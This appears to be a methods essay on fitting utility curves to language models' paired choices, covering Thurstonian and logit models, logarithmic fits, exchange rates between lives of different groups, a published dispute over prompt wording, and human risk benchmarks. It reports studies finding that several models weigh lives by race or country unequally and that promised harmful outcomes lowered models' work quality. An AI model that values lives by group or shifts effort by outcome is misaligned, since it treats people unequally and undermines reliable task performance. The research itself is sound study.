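where p is the observed share for a pair, P is the share the formula predicts, and the sum runs over all the pairs. If the observed share is 84%, a prediction of 84% adds 0.44 to the total, a prediction of 60% adds 0.58, and a prediction of 99% adds 0.75. Overconfident predictions cost the most, so a few surprising answers can pull two outcomes closer together.

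The units of value are arbitrary. Doubling every average and every standard deviation leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does adding the same number to every average. Researchers therefore have to set the scale by convention, and *Moment estimation in paired comparison models with a growing number of subjects* (2025) does this by setting the standard deviation in its formula to 1. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes a simpler version of Mazeika and colleagues' procedure, with 12,500 comparisons among 500 items and a standard deviation of 1 for every item, so that an 84% share means a gap of 1.41. Researchers can compare slopes from two studies only after putting them on the same scale.

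Giving every outcome its own variance, as Mazeika and colleagues do, usually makes the formula match the choice shares better. It also doubles the number of parameters and can affect the curvature. If the fit assigns larger variances to larger quantities, the same choice shares will imply larger gaps at the top of the range, and the curve will look straighter.

Unanimous answers also cause difficulty because Φ never reaches 100%. If the model picks $100,000 over $1,000 in all 20 answers, fitting that pair alone would push the two estimated values infinitely far apart. A chain of closer comparisons keeps the gap finite. If $100,000 beats a car 84% of the time, the car beats a holiday 84% of the time and the holiday beats $1,000 84% of the time, the values of $100,000 and $1,000 are three units apart when all the variances are 0.5. The distances along the money curve therefore depend on the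 other goods, and the researcher needs enough of them with values spread across the whole range. The distances also depend on the assumed form of the noise, so the curvature is only as reliable as that assumption.

### Fitting the logarithm

For each good, Mazeika and colleagues then regress the average values on the logarithm of the quantity:

U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X

The intercept b_X is the fitted value of a single unit, and the slope a_X is the amount added each time the quantity grows about 2.7-fold. The slope shows the size of differences in the quantity relative to the noise in the model's choices, and it does not affect the curvature.

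They drop a good from the exchange rates if the mean squared error of its regression is above 0.05. At the cut-off, the curve typically misses the fitted values by about 0.22. If each variance is 0.5, an error of that size would turn an even choice into a 59–41 split. This cut-off is reasonable for a good whose values range over several units, but lenient for one whose values hardly change. If a model's choices don't depend on quantity, the good's values will all be close together and the regression will pass with a slope near zero. Reporting the slope and the share of variation the regression explains would reveal such cases.

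### Exchange rates

Two fitted curves show how much of one good has the same value as a given amount of another. Set the value of N_i units of good i equal to the value of N_j units of good j:

a_i ln(N_i) + b_i = a_j ln(N_j) + b_j

Solving for N_i gives

N_i = N_j^(a_j / a_i) × exp((b_j − b_i) / a_i)

If the slopes are equal, the exponent on N_j is 1 and the formula becomes N_i = N_j × exp((b_j − b_i) / a_i). One unit of j is then worth the same number of units of i at any quantity. If the slopes differ, the exchange rate changes with the quantity.

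In an invented example, good i has a = 1 and b = 0, and good j has a = 0.8 and b = 1. The formula then becomes N_i = 2.718 × N_j^0.8.

| Units of j | Equivalent units of i | Units of i per unit of j |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 17 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 108 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 683 | 0.68 |

Ten units of j are worth more than ten of i, but a thousand units of j are worth less than a thousand of i. The curves cross at about 148 units, so someone who tested only smaller quantities, or only larger ones, would miss the reversal.

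The exchange rate also depends on which good the question starts from. Starting from 10 units of j, the equivalent is 17 units of i, or 1.7 units of i per unit of j. Starting from 10 units of i, the equivalent is 5.1 units of j, or nearly 2.0 units of i per unit of j. Mazeika and colleagues combine the forward and backward comparisons into one reciprocal rate to express every good in terms of a single reference good. In the example, a geometric mean of the two rates would give about 1.8. A single number is convenient for a chart, but it hides how the rate changes with quantity, so the chart should at least include the quantities used to calculate it.

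Exchange rates are also sensitive to errors when the slope is small, because the formula divides by a_i before taking the exponential. An error of 0.22 in the value of j changes the exchange rate by a factor of about 1.25 if a_i is 1, and by a factor of about 3 if a_i is 0.2. Some exchange rates may also fall outside the range of quantities in the questions. If the researcher never asked about more than 100 units of i, the 683 in the table is an extrapolation.

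In one respect, estimating exchange rates requires weaker assumptions than estimating curvature. Two amounts of equal value stay equal if we stretch or compress the whole value scale. A study that assumes the wrong noise can therefore get the curvature wrong but still get the exchange rates right, as long as the error distorts every good's values in the same way.

### Putting the curve into the choice model

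A researcher who is willing to assume the logarithm can skip the separate values and estimate the slopes and intercepts directly from the choices. This usually means a logit model, in which the log-odds of choosing an option equal the difference in value:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a_x ln(N_x) + b_x − a_y ln(N_y) − b_y + c

Here P is the probability of choosing option x, and the constant c is the bonus for being option A when x is listed first. The sign of c flips when y is listed first. For two amounts of the same good, the intercepts cancel, leaving a[ln(N_x) − ln(N_y)] plus the position term. An open-weight model makes the estimation particularly easy. Buchanan and Foster regress the gap between the two answer scores on the differences between the options, with a constant for position, instead of counting choices.

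The logit formula is similar to the Thurstonian one, differing mainly for choices where one option is strongly favored. *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025), which is about judgments such as how loud or distorted a sound is, presents the two side by side. When each item has its own score, the logit version is called the Bradley–Terry model.

| Choice share | Thurstonian gap (variances adding up to 1) | Logit gap | Logit gap, rescaled to equal 1 at 84% |
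|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 84% | 1 | 1.7 | 1 |
| 97.7% | 2 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| 99.9% | 3 | 6.6 | 4.0 |

The two scales agree closely up to about 84%, but the logit gives larger gaps near unanimity. If switching scales changes a fitted curve's shape, the curve depends too much on near-unanimous pairs.

The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard*, a later project from the group behind *Utility Engineering*, uses the Bradley–Terry version. Models choose between two people, companies or countries, once in each order, and give a brief reason before each choice. The resulting scale resembles the one for chess ratings, and a difference of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1 that the model chooses the higher-rated option. The options have no quantities attached, so these rankings cannot supply a value curve.

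*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), for example, builds a formula into the choice model from the start. It fits a logit model to a language model's choices to estimate the weight of each feature, then uses the weights to calculate how much the language model would pay for that feature. Economists often use a more elaborate logit that lets the weights differ between people. The researchers left this out because, they argued, repeated answers from one model differ only through sampling noise. A study that uses personas with different incomes or tastes would need to let the weights differ again.

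One-step fitting needs far fewer parameters. With ten goods at ten quantities each, the full Thurstonian model has 200 parameters, a mean and a variance for each of the 100 outcomes. The logit has only ten slopes, ten intercepts and the position term. Every answer about money helps estimate money's slope and intercept, so a modest set of questions may be enough.

It also keeps the quantities in order. The two-step method doesn't use the fact that $800,000 is more than $600,000. If the questions never compare the two directly, $600,000 may get the higher value just because it was compared with less valued outcomes, even though the model would choose the larger sum every time if asked. This error also affects the values of outcomes that the model compared with only one of the sums. A logarithmic curve with a positive slope cannot produce this reversal.

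However, the one-step method can't reveal a shape that its formula excludes. If value levels off after $100,000, a logarithmic logit will still return a slope, and the plateau will appear only as poor predictions. The two-step method would show the plateau directly, as estimated values that stop rising, so it is the better choice when the shape is in question and there is enough data to estimate each value well.

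One compromise is to give every quantity its own value but require the values to rise with the quantity. The researcher should first ask the model directly about a sample of pairs that differ only in quantity, to check that it prefers more. If it doesn't, the constraint would hide an important finding.

Neither the logit nor the Thurstonian formula handles choices between two amounts of the same good very well. With a slope of 1 and no position bias, the logit predicts that a language model offered $10 or $20 will take the $10 a third of the time, and the same for $1,000 or $2,000. In practice, the model will nearly always take the larger sum. Its choices between money and a car may vary even when it consistently chooses more money over less, because whatever shifts its valuation of one sum also shifts its valuation of the other. Both formulas treat the noise in the two valuations as independent,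 so under either one, such consistent choices imply a large difference in value. Estimating the slope from comparisons between different goods is safer, with the same-good pairs kept as a check.

### Checking the fit

Before using a curve, a researcher should check that it predicts choices left out of the fit, ranks larger amounts above smaller ones, stays stable over repeated runs, and does better than a straight line or a power curve.

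Mazeika and colleagues test their fitted values on randomly chosen pairs held out from the fitting. GPT-4o preferred the outcome with the higher fitted value in 92.0% of these pairs. When they replaced the model's answers with random ones, accuracy fell to 50.3%. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), which studies whether models produce better work when the prize is an outcome they rank highly, set a pass mark of 85%, and all 28 fits exceeded it.

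High accuracy is necessary, but it reveals little about curvature because it measures only whether the fit predicts the winning option. A fit that predicts 55% when the model chose the option 95% of the time still counts as correct. The researcher should also compare the predicted shares with the observed ones, especially for close pairs, using the same measure of mismatch used to fit the values. A two-step study should then repeat the test with each outcome's separate value replaced by its point on the logarithmic curve. If the predictions get noticeably worse, the curve leaves out some of the information in the choices. A more demanding version of the test leaves out every question about one quantity, such as $5,000, and predicts those choices from the rest.

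To check that the fitted values rank more of a good above less, researchers can count the pairs of quantities that are in the wrong order and ask the model to choose between the two amounts in each. If it chooses the larger amount, the fitted values need more data. If it chooses the smaller one, it may have misread the question, or it may prefer less of that good.

Testing whether a curve is stable requires new answers from the model, preferably to reworded questions. Mazeika and colleagues varied the language, grammar, framing and option labels, and in another test put the questions after long software engineering logs. They found high correlations between the values from the different versions. But values can correlate highly even when the curvature changes, so comparing the estimated curvature across runs is more informative. For example, at quantities of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, a logarithmic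 curve and a power curve with ρ = 0.75 have a correlation of 0.97, yet the last tenfold increase is worth the same as the first on the logarithmic curve and about three times as much on the power curve.

Researchers can estimate the remaining uncertainty by resampling the data and repeating the whole fit. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* does this 1,000 times, resampling items. For a value curve, the resampling should cover whole questions as well as individual answers, and each repetition should include both steps. The standard errors from the final regression are misleading on their own because they treat the fitted values as exact.

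The logarithm should also be compared with other curves. Almost any smooth curve looks straight over a narrow range. Between 100 and 200 units, a straight line explains about 99% of the variation in a logarithm, but over tenfold steps from 1 to 10,000 it explains only 58%. The quantities should therefore cover several orders of magnitude, as long as the larger ones still make sense for the good.

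The power family includes both the straight line (ρ = 0) and the logarithm (ρ = 1), so the researcher can estimate ρ and report the range of values that fit the choices about equally well. A range of 0.9 to 1.1 supports the logarithm, while a range of 0.3 to 1.4 is too wide to determine the shape. For outcomes described as gains, the comparison should also include the curve a ln(N + c) + b, where c is what the person already has. Mazeika and colleagues similarly fitted both an exponential and a hyperbolic curve to models' valuations of delayed payments and measured the error of each.

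## What the logarithmic fits show

Mazeika and colleagues illustrate their logarithmic fits with GPT-4o's choices about wellbeing. The recipients were ten public figures, a middle-class American, an AI agent developed by OpenAI, and GPT-4o itself. The amounts ranged from about a tenth of a quality-adjusted life year to about ten years. On a plot of value against the logarithm of the quantity, each recipient's fitted values lie close to a straight line, as they should if the curve is logarithmic. GPT-4o answered without a persona, so the curves describe its default choices rather than those of an imagined person.

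It is harder to establish how often the logarithm fits other goods this closely. Mazeika and colleagues say that it "often" fits very closely, and they drop any good whose mean squared error exceeds 0.05. The version they presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 does not give the number dropped. All thirteen recipients of wellbeing also appear in the chart of exchange rates, so the rule seems to have removed none of them. For lives in different countries and religions, the paper shows only the exchange rates of the groups that passed, so a reader cannot tell how many failed.

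The cut-off is also too loose to distinguish logarithmic curves from similar ones. Suppose a good's true curve is a power curve with ρ = 0.75, and its values span three units over a hundredfold range of quantities. The second tenfold increase is then worth 1.8 times the first. A logarithmic fit would still have a mean squared error of only 0.02 to 0.03, depending on how many quantities the questions covered, and the good would pass. A good with ρ = 1.25 would also pass, although its second tenfold increase is worth little more than half the first. Layard and colleagues estimated ρ at 1.26 for people's income, so a model that reproduced their estimate exactly could pass the cut-off for a logarithmic curve.

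### Where the spacing comes from

Even a perfect logarithmic fit would leave open what the curve measures. The difficulty builds up in four steps:

1. Choices between sure outcomes fix only a ranking, as Mazeika and colleagues themselves acknowledge. If a model always prefers more lives saved to fewer, values of 1, 2 and 3 for saving 1, 10 and 100 people describe its choices as well as values of 1, 10 and 100 do.
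2. The Thurstonian model gets the distances from how inconsistent the answers are.
3. Suppose a model picks 20 people in one country over 10 in another as often as it picks 200 over 100. The fit then has to put the same distance between 10 and 20 as between 100 and 200, and a curve on which every doubling adds the same amount is a logarithm.
4. A model could produce those choice shares while valuing every life equally, if the noise in its judgments grew in proportion to the numbers.

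The last step holds exactly for one kind of noise. Let the value of saving N people be N itself, and let each judgment multiply it by a random factor e^ε, where ε is normally distributed. The model picks 20 over 10 whenever 20e^ε₁ is greater than 10e^ε₂. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

ln(20) + ε₁ > ln(10) + ε₂

which is the rule for a chooser with a logarithmic value curve and ordinary additive noise. The two choosers give identical answers to every question about sure outcomes, so asking more often doesn't help. Adding other goods doesn't help either if the noise multiplies their values in the same way.

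With additive noise, the two explanations' predictions differ only very slightly. The table compares a logarithmic curve whose noise has a constant standard deviation of 0.3 with a straight line whose noise has a standard deviation of 30% of the quantity.

| Larger quantity as a multiple of the smaller | Larger chosen: logarithmic value | Larger chosen: straight-line value |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 67% | 67% |
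| 1.5 | 83% | 82% |
| 2 | 95% | 93% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 99% |

Mazeika and colleagues fit a separate variance for each outcome, so their model could represent either column. But they collect 20 answers per pair, which gives a standard error of about 5 percentage points when the true share is 95%. That error is too large to distinguish the columns using any single pair, and distinguishing them using even a large set of pairs would depend on the noise being exactly normal.

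Nineteenth-century psychologists faced the same problem with sensations. Ernst Weber found that people notice a difference between two weights when it exceeds a roughly constant fraction of the weight, so they notice an extra 20 grams in an envelope but not in a suitcase. Gustav Fechner then assumed that every just noticeable difference is an equal step in sensation. This implies that sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus, which is known as the Weber–Fechner law. People compare numbers in a similar way, and find 2 and 3 easier to tell apart than 8 and 9.

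But Fechner's assumption can fail. People tell lines apart by the ratio of their lengths, yet they say a 20-centimetre line looks about twice as long as a 10-centimetre one. How well someone can distinguish two quantities therefore doesn't settle how large the difference seems, let alone how much it is worth. A language model that represents numbers mostly by their ratio would give logarithmic fits for dollars, lives and years, whatever each was worth.

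We have good reason to expect extra income to be worth less as people get richer, because they meet their most pressing needs first. It is much less clear why the thousandth life saved should be worth less than the first, since the thousandth person has just as much to lose. I would therefore trust a logarithmic curve somewhat more for money than for lives, even if both fitted equally well.

### Tests that would separate the explanations

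Gambles over the same quantities would provide the best evidence on this question. Suppose the model must choose between saving 20 people for certain and a gamble with equal chances of saving 1 person or 100. An expected-utility chooser with a logarithmic value curve would value the gamble the same as saving 10 people for certain, so it would save the 20. One with a linear value curve would value the gamble the same as saving 50.5 people, so it would take the gamble. Proportional noise would make these choices less consistent but would not reverse them.

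Mazeika and colleagues ran a broader version of this test. They fitted values to gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared each value with the probability-weighted average of the values of the gamble's outcomes. The gap was smaller for models that scored higher on MMLU, an exam of general academic knowledge. The same trend held when the question left the odds unstated, as with the winner of a future election. This is evidence that the spacing between values is meaningful, because a badly stretched scale would give gambles values far from those averages. But the published result averages over many kinds of outcome. An even gamble between 1 and 100 people would be a better test, since the two explanations place it 1.6 units apart on a logarithmic scale with a slope of 1.

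A useful control would be a good whose value must rise linearly with quantity, such as tickets in a raffle with a million tickets and one prize. Each ticket adds the same chance of winning, so 200 tickets should be worth twice as much as 100. If the fitted curve for tickets were also logarithmic, the curvature would probably come from how the model handles numbers.

Researchers could also change the numbers in the question while keeping the outcomes the same. If 1,000 patients are ill and 10 or 20 are saved, then 990 or 980 die. The numbers of survivors differ by a factor of two, but the numbers of deaths differ by only about 1%. A model that relies on the ratio of the printed numbers should be far less consistent when the question states deaths. People also answer differently when a question mentions losses, so the comparison would need to account for this.

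Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 paid 1 to 60 months later, and estimated the later sum that each model valued the same as the $1,000. These estimates avoid the problem of noise because equal values stay equal however the scale is stretched. GPT-4o's discount curve was close to a hyperbola, which falls steeply at first and then levels off, as people's discount curves tend to do. More capable models tended to fit this shape better.

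Even this resemblance could come from how the models treat numbers. A chooser who discounts at a constant rate values a payment due in t months at e^(−kt) times its immediate value. If the chooser registers the delay as ln(1 + t) instead of t, the formula becomes 1/(1 + t)^k, which is a hyperbola when k is 1. Compressing numbers logarithmically could therefore produce both the logarithmic curves and the hyperbolic ones. The models could also have picked up this habit from people.

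### The dispute over the wording

The commenter nostalgebraist reran parts of the experiment and argued in an online discussion that the model is judging how good a piece of news is, not what a life is worth, because the prompt describes the options as observations about the world. News that someone in Nigeria survived malaria is plainly good, but the same news from the United States is more ambiguous, because malaria is so rare there that the case might point to an outbreak. A model could therefore prefer the Nigerian news without valuing Nigerian lives more.

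Mazeika, the study's lead author, replied that the wording was deliberate and that the values describe states of the world relative to an assumed baseline. He still thinks it is fair to call this valuing lives in one country above those in another, but accepts that others may disagree. He also pointed out that the experiment mentions terminal illness, which occurs everywhere, so hearing of 1,000 patients in a large country doesn't suggest anything unusual. This reasonably answers the malaria example, but nostalgebraist had meant that example as an extreme case of a more general problem.

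The objection matters for the shape of the curve as well as for comparisons between countries. News that 1,000 people survived a rare disease suggests a larger outbreak than news that 10 did. If the implied harm grows with the number saved, the fitted curve will flatten even when every life counts equally.

When nostalgebraist reworded the prompt to make clear that only one of the two outcomes would happen, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini showed much weaker preferences between nationalities and between religions. Mazeika replied that he would not expect exactly the same values, because the new wording implies different states of the world. That is consistent with his account, but a researcher still has at least two sets of values and no human data to choose between them.

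Nostalgebraist and Mazeika also disagreed about how noisy the model's choices are. When nostalgebraist repeatedly gave GPT-4o mini the same prompt, asking it to choose between $30 and saving a life, the probability of choosing the life was sometimes about 40% and sometimes about 90%. On a Thurstonian scale where the variances add up to 1, that changes the estimated utility difference between the two options by about 1.5 units. Mazeika found that the model chose the life more than 95% of the time, and reported nearly identical exchange rates across repeated runs. The instability may therefore be limited to certain prompts or ways of calling the model, but it is worth checking for in any method that estimates utility differences from choice probabilities.

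Nostalgebraist also found that the fit put some sums of money in the wrong order, such as $600,000 above $800,000, and so doubted the quality of the estimates. Mazeika agreed that the data are noisy and said that asking about every pair often puts the sums in the right order. He added that money served only as a measuring stick in the experiment on lives, and that nearly all of it ranked below the lives. The errors in the money rankings therefore don't undermine the comparisons between countries, but the experiment is a poor source for a money curve because it had few close comparisons to determine the distances between sums.

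Mazeika pointed out that nothing forced the separately fitted values to follow a logarithm, and that "they just turned out that way". He is right that this is a finding about the models' choices, but it doesn't show whether the choices follow a logarithm because of what the quantities are worth or because of how the models distinguish between them.

Mazeika also said that forthcoming results showed exchange rates much closer to 1 when the models reasoned before answering. The NeurIPS version does not include those results. He compared direct and reasoned answers to fast and slow thinking in people, and concluded that the models have no single utility function because the value of an outcome depends on how much computation goes into considering it. Exchange rates near 1 would show that the curves for different groups had moved closer together, but each curve could still bend as much as before.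 To find out whether reasoning changes the curvature, researchers would have to estimate ρ from both direct and reasoned answers.

### Exchange rates in newer models

*Frontier LLM race sex exchange rates* applied a similar method to later models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.1 and Grok 4 Fast. Most still gave unequal weight to lives from different groups. Grok 4 Fast was an exception, treating races and sexes roughly equally. GPT-5 treated most racial groups alike but valued white lives about a twentieth as much as the others, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 distinguished between all the groups.

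These results extend the finding of unequal exchange rates to newer models, but they do not test whether value grows logarithmically, because a logarithmic curve and a straight line can give the same exchange rate. A replication of the curve would have to report the fit for every good, including goods where the fit failed, and compare it with the fits for other values of ρ.

A large exchange rate may mean that the model responds only weakly to quantity. Suppose the fits for two groups have the same slope, but the intercept for one is 0.6 higher. If the slope is 1, one life in the favoured group is worth 1.8 in the other. If the slope is 0.2, it is worth 20. The model's preference for the group is equally strong in both cases, but in the second it barely responds to the number of lives, so many more lives in the other group are needed to offset that preference. Anyone reporting a rate of 20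 should therefore report the slope as well.

### How people respond to large numbers

People also respond weakly to the number of lives at stake. In a survey from the early 1990s, Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to prevent the deaths of 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. A logarithmic curve that values one bird at zero would make 200,000 birds worth about 1.6 times as much as 2,000, so the answers were flatter than that curve.

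Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and others found something similar for human lives in 1997. People thought it more worthwhile to save 4,500 refugees in a camp of 11,000 than the same number in a camp of 250,000. They evidently cared about the share of the camp saved as well as the number of people. Psychologists call this declining sensitivity to lives "psychophysical numbing", by analogy with Weber's and Fechner's work on the senses.

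A model with a logarithmic curve for lives could therefore be imitating people quite well. But the human results don't settle how much lives matter, because many people who give such answers would agree, on reflection, that 200 lives matter twice as much as 100. A policymaker who used the curve would build in a bias that the respondents themselves might reject.

These studies also don't provide a human curve to compare with GPT-4o's. In the bird survey, each person saw only one number, while the models' prompts show both options together, which makes a difference in quantity much harder to overlook. Survey respondents also answered questions about payments and ratings instead of making forced choices between outcomes.

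Mazeika and colleagues put their questions only to language models, not to people. The citizens in their simulated assembly were census profiles played by Llama 3.3 70B, six for each question. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the assembly's choices, and its agreement with the majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. These figures measure agreement between two language models, and they describe their work with simulated people as a proof of concept. A direct comparison with people would need a human sample answering the same forced choices over the same quantities, with the options in both orders.

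### Whether preferred outcomes act as incentives

People's strong preferences usually affect their behavior as well as their survey answers. Someone who prefers a large bonus to a small one, for example, will often work harder for the large one. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) looked for the same link in seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The paper fitted each model's preferences over animals, religions, countries and policies. The fits predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices, ranging from 88.9% to 100%.

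The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. According to the prompt, a sponsor would fund an outcome if the entry won, such as saving 1,000 people from a particular country. Each task came in two versions, one with an outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking and one from the bottom third. Three language models judged which entry was better without seeing the promised outcome.

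| Comparison | How often the first version won, ties excluded |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make an effort against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The preferred outcome made no detectable difference to the quality of the work. The 95% confidence interval ran from 48.7% to 53.6%, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. An instruction to try harder improved the work in 25 of the 28, so the models had room to do better and the judges could detect improvement. Larger gaps in fitted value did not help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing the essays.

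The test is limited because three of the four sets of outcomes consisted of lives saved, so the less preferred prize was often a good one too. The harmful outcomes did make the writing worse, which shows that consequences can affect the models' performance. But the researchers chose those outcomes because developers had probably trained models to avoid them, so the effect may have little to do with the fitted rankings. The researchers also did not test the most capable models available.

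Mazeika and colleagues found evidence on the other side when they asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted value more than 60% of the time, which shows that the preferences carry over from forced choices to free text. But the models were still stating preferences, and their answers had no effect on the paintings.

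The fitted curves are therefore good summaries of what models choose when asked, but there is little reason so far to treat the curves as goals the models work towards. A simulated respondent doesn't need such goals, since it only has to predict what a person would choose.

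## Curvature estimated from gambles

Choices between sure outcomes give only a ranking of those outcomes, but choices between gambles also depend on how far apart the outcomes are in value. This is because a person who maximises expected utility multiplies each outcome's value by its probability and adds up the results.

Suppose we offer her an even chance of $100 or $200 and ask what sure amount she would find exactly as good. This amount is the gamble's certainty equivalent, C:

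u(C) = ½ u(100) + ½ u(200)

C depends on the curvature but not on the scale of the curve.

| Relative risk aversion (ρ) | C for an even chance of $100 or $200 | C for an even chance of $10 or $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (straight line) | $150 | $505 |
| 0.5 | $146 | $303 |
| 1 (logarithm) | $141 | $100 |
| 2 | $133 | $20 |

Estimating ρ from the gamble between $100 and $200 requires a very precise answer. An answer of $145 implies a ρ of about 0.6, $140 about 1.2 and $135 about 1.8, so rounding to the nearest $5 can change the estimate a lot. The estimate is much less sensitive to rounding when the payoffs are further apart, such as $10 and $1,000.

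Buchanan and Foster, whose twelve models were all risk averse about portfolios, cite a proof by Apesteguia and Ballester that a random utility model can fail to identify ρ from choice frequencies. As ρ grows, the differences in value between options can shrink relative to the noise, which moves the choice probabilities back towards 50%. For example, in a logit that multiplies differences in value by 20, the predicted share choosing a sure $4 over an even chance of $2 or $8 is 78% when ρ is 2, 67% when it is 3 and 53% when it is 5. A share of 67% also fits a ρ of about 1.2, so a researcher needs several different gambles to tell mild risk aversion from extreme risk aversion.

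### Benchmarks from people

In 2002 the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury published a widely used test, a list of ten choices between a safer gamble, which pays $2 or $1.60, and a riskier one, which pays $3.85 or 10 cents. Both gambles have a 10% chance of the higher payoff in the first row, and the chance rises by 10 percentage points a row, to 100% in the last. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), which adapts this kind of list for language models, explains that the point where a person switches to the riskier gamble measures her risk aversion. Someone who cares only about expected value switches in the fifth row. Someone with a ρ of 0.5 switches in the seventh, and someone with a logarithmic curve in the ninth. Anyone with a ρ above about 1.4 switches in the last row, so the list can't distinguish people with a ρ of 1.5 from people with a ρ of 5.

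Holt and Laury found that most people were risk averse at these stakes. Much larger payoffs made people far more cautious when the money was real, but had little effect when it was hypothetical. All payoffs are hypothetical for a language model, so the fairest human comparison may be with people who also faced hypothetical payoffs.

An average also hides large differences between people. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) examines the investment choices of 154 people, and its examples include one person whose choices fit a logarithmic curve, one who was nearly risk-neutral, and one who seemed infinitely risk-averse.

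The other main benchmark is prospect theory, which Kahneman developed with the psychologist Amos Tversky. It measures outcomes as gains and losses from where a person stands, and gives losses their own curve:

v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses

When α is below 1, each further dollar gained adds less value. When β is below 1, each further dollar lost hurts less, which makes people willing to gamble to avoid a sure loss. λ (lambda) measures loss aversion, the extra weight of a loss compared with an equal gain. The standard human estimates, from Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 paper, are 0.88 for α and β and 2.25 for λ. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) also cites a recent meta-analysis that puts λ at 1.96. For gains, ρ is 1 − α, so the human curve has a ρ of 0.12 and is much straighter than a logarithm.

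People can be cautious despite such a straight curve because prospect theory also distorts probabilities. It replaces each probability p with a weight:

w(p) = p^φ / (p^φ + (1 − p)^φ)^(1/φ)

When φ (phi) is 1, the weights equal the probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman estimated it at 0.61 for gains, which makes a 10% chance count as about 19% and a 50% chance as about 42%.

This distortion can look exactly like curvature. With α at 0.88 and undistorted probabilities, the certainty equivalent of an even chance of $100 or $200 is $149. If the 50% chance of $200 is weighted as 42%, the certainty equivalent falls to $141, the same as for someone with a logarithmic curve and no distortion. It takes a second even gamble to separate the two explanations. For an even chance of $10 or $1,000, the certainty equivalent is $100 with the logarithmic curve and about $384 with α at 0.88 and the 42% weight.

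### Rabin's argument about small stakes

In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin showed that the curvature of the utility of wealth can't explain why people are cautious about small sums. Suppose a person turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, and would do so at any level of wealth. If she maximises the expected utility of her wealth, the next $110 is worth no more to her than the last $100. If her utility curve is concave, a dollar at the top of that $210 range is worth at most 10/11 as much to her as a dollar at the bottom. The same applies to the next $210, and so on. By the time she is $21,000 richer, a further dollar is worth less than a ten-thousandth of what it was at the start. Because extra dollars lose value this quickly, she would turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, however large.

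Hardly anyone is that cautious, so people must refuse the small bet for other reasons. Possible reasons include loss aversion and the habit of judging each gamble separately from everything else they own.

The numbers in the power family are just as implausible. Someone with $50,000 would need a ρ of about 45 to refuse the bet. On a logarithmic curve over her total wealth, the certainty equivalent of an even chance of $100 or $200 would be $149.98, because $100 hardly changes how rich she is. The $141 in the table applies only if she has no other wealth.

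Most of the experiments below make that assumption by putting only the prize into the formula. The resulting ρ summarizes how cautious someone is about small gambles, but it may combine curvature with loss aversion, distorted probabilities and mistakes. It isn't directly comparable to the 1.26 that Layard and colleagues estimated for income. The problem is worse for a language model, which has no wealth unless a persona includes it.

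### An early attempt with GPT-4

In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) fitted prospect theory to the choices of language models that developers have since replaced. They presented 56 gambles, each with seven sure amounts to accept or reject, and estimated each gamble's certainty equivalent from the point where the model switched between rejecting and accepting. They asked every question 100 times. Of the nine models tested, only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo switched consistently enough to analyse.

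GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo were both less cautious than people about gains and hardly distorted the probabilities of gains. GPT-4 Turbo took risks to avoid losses, as people do, while GPT-4 stayed cautious. The human figures came from the 1992 paper, not from people answering the same questions.

The main weakness is that the prompt stated each gamble's expected value. A model that only compared this number with the sure amounts would produce a straight value curve and undistorted probabilities, much like the results for gains. Ross and colleagues also tried to change GPT-4's attitude to risk. Telling it to be risk averse had little effect, but showing it one example of a cautious choice worked. When it played a teenager, it became less loss averse but no less risk averse, so a persona can change one part of the curve without changing another.

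### The same gambles for models and people

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave the same gambles to 20 models and to 360 people in the United States. Seven of the models were commercial systems: GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, DeepSeek Chat, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The others were open-weight Qwen and Olmo models, including some intermediate training versions. The study used three pairs of gambles:

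- a 33% chance of $100, or a 34% chance of $96
- an 80% chance of $5,000, or $3,500 for certain
- a 10% chance of $7, or a 20% chance of $4

Each pair appeared once as gains and once as losses. Some questions stated the payoffs and probabilities. Others showed two histories of 20 or 100 past payoffs, drawn at random from the same gambles, and left the respondent to work out the odds. The models answered each question ten times in both orders, with no explanation, a one-sentence explanation or a short mathematical one.

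The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, chose almost as if they were maximising expected value, and their choices had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with that rule. Conversational models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku, had correlations below 0.5 and often changed their answers when the order or the framing changed. Neither group's choices were close to people's. The highest correlation between a commercial model and the human choices was 0.42, for Claude Haiku. The human choices had a correlation of only 0.14 with expected value, but Ge and colleagues had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from it.

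People and models differ much less in their fitted curves than in their choices. When the question stated the odds, the exponent (σ in their notation, equal to 1 − ρ) was 0.87 for people and between 0.79 and 0.93 for the seven commercial models. Ge and colleagues conclude that people and models have similar risk preferences but differ in how decisively they choose.

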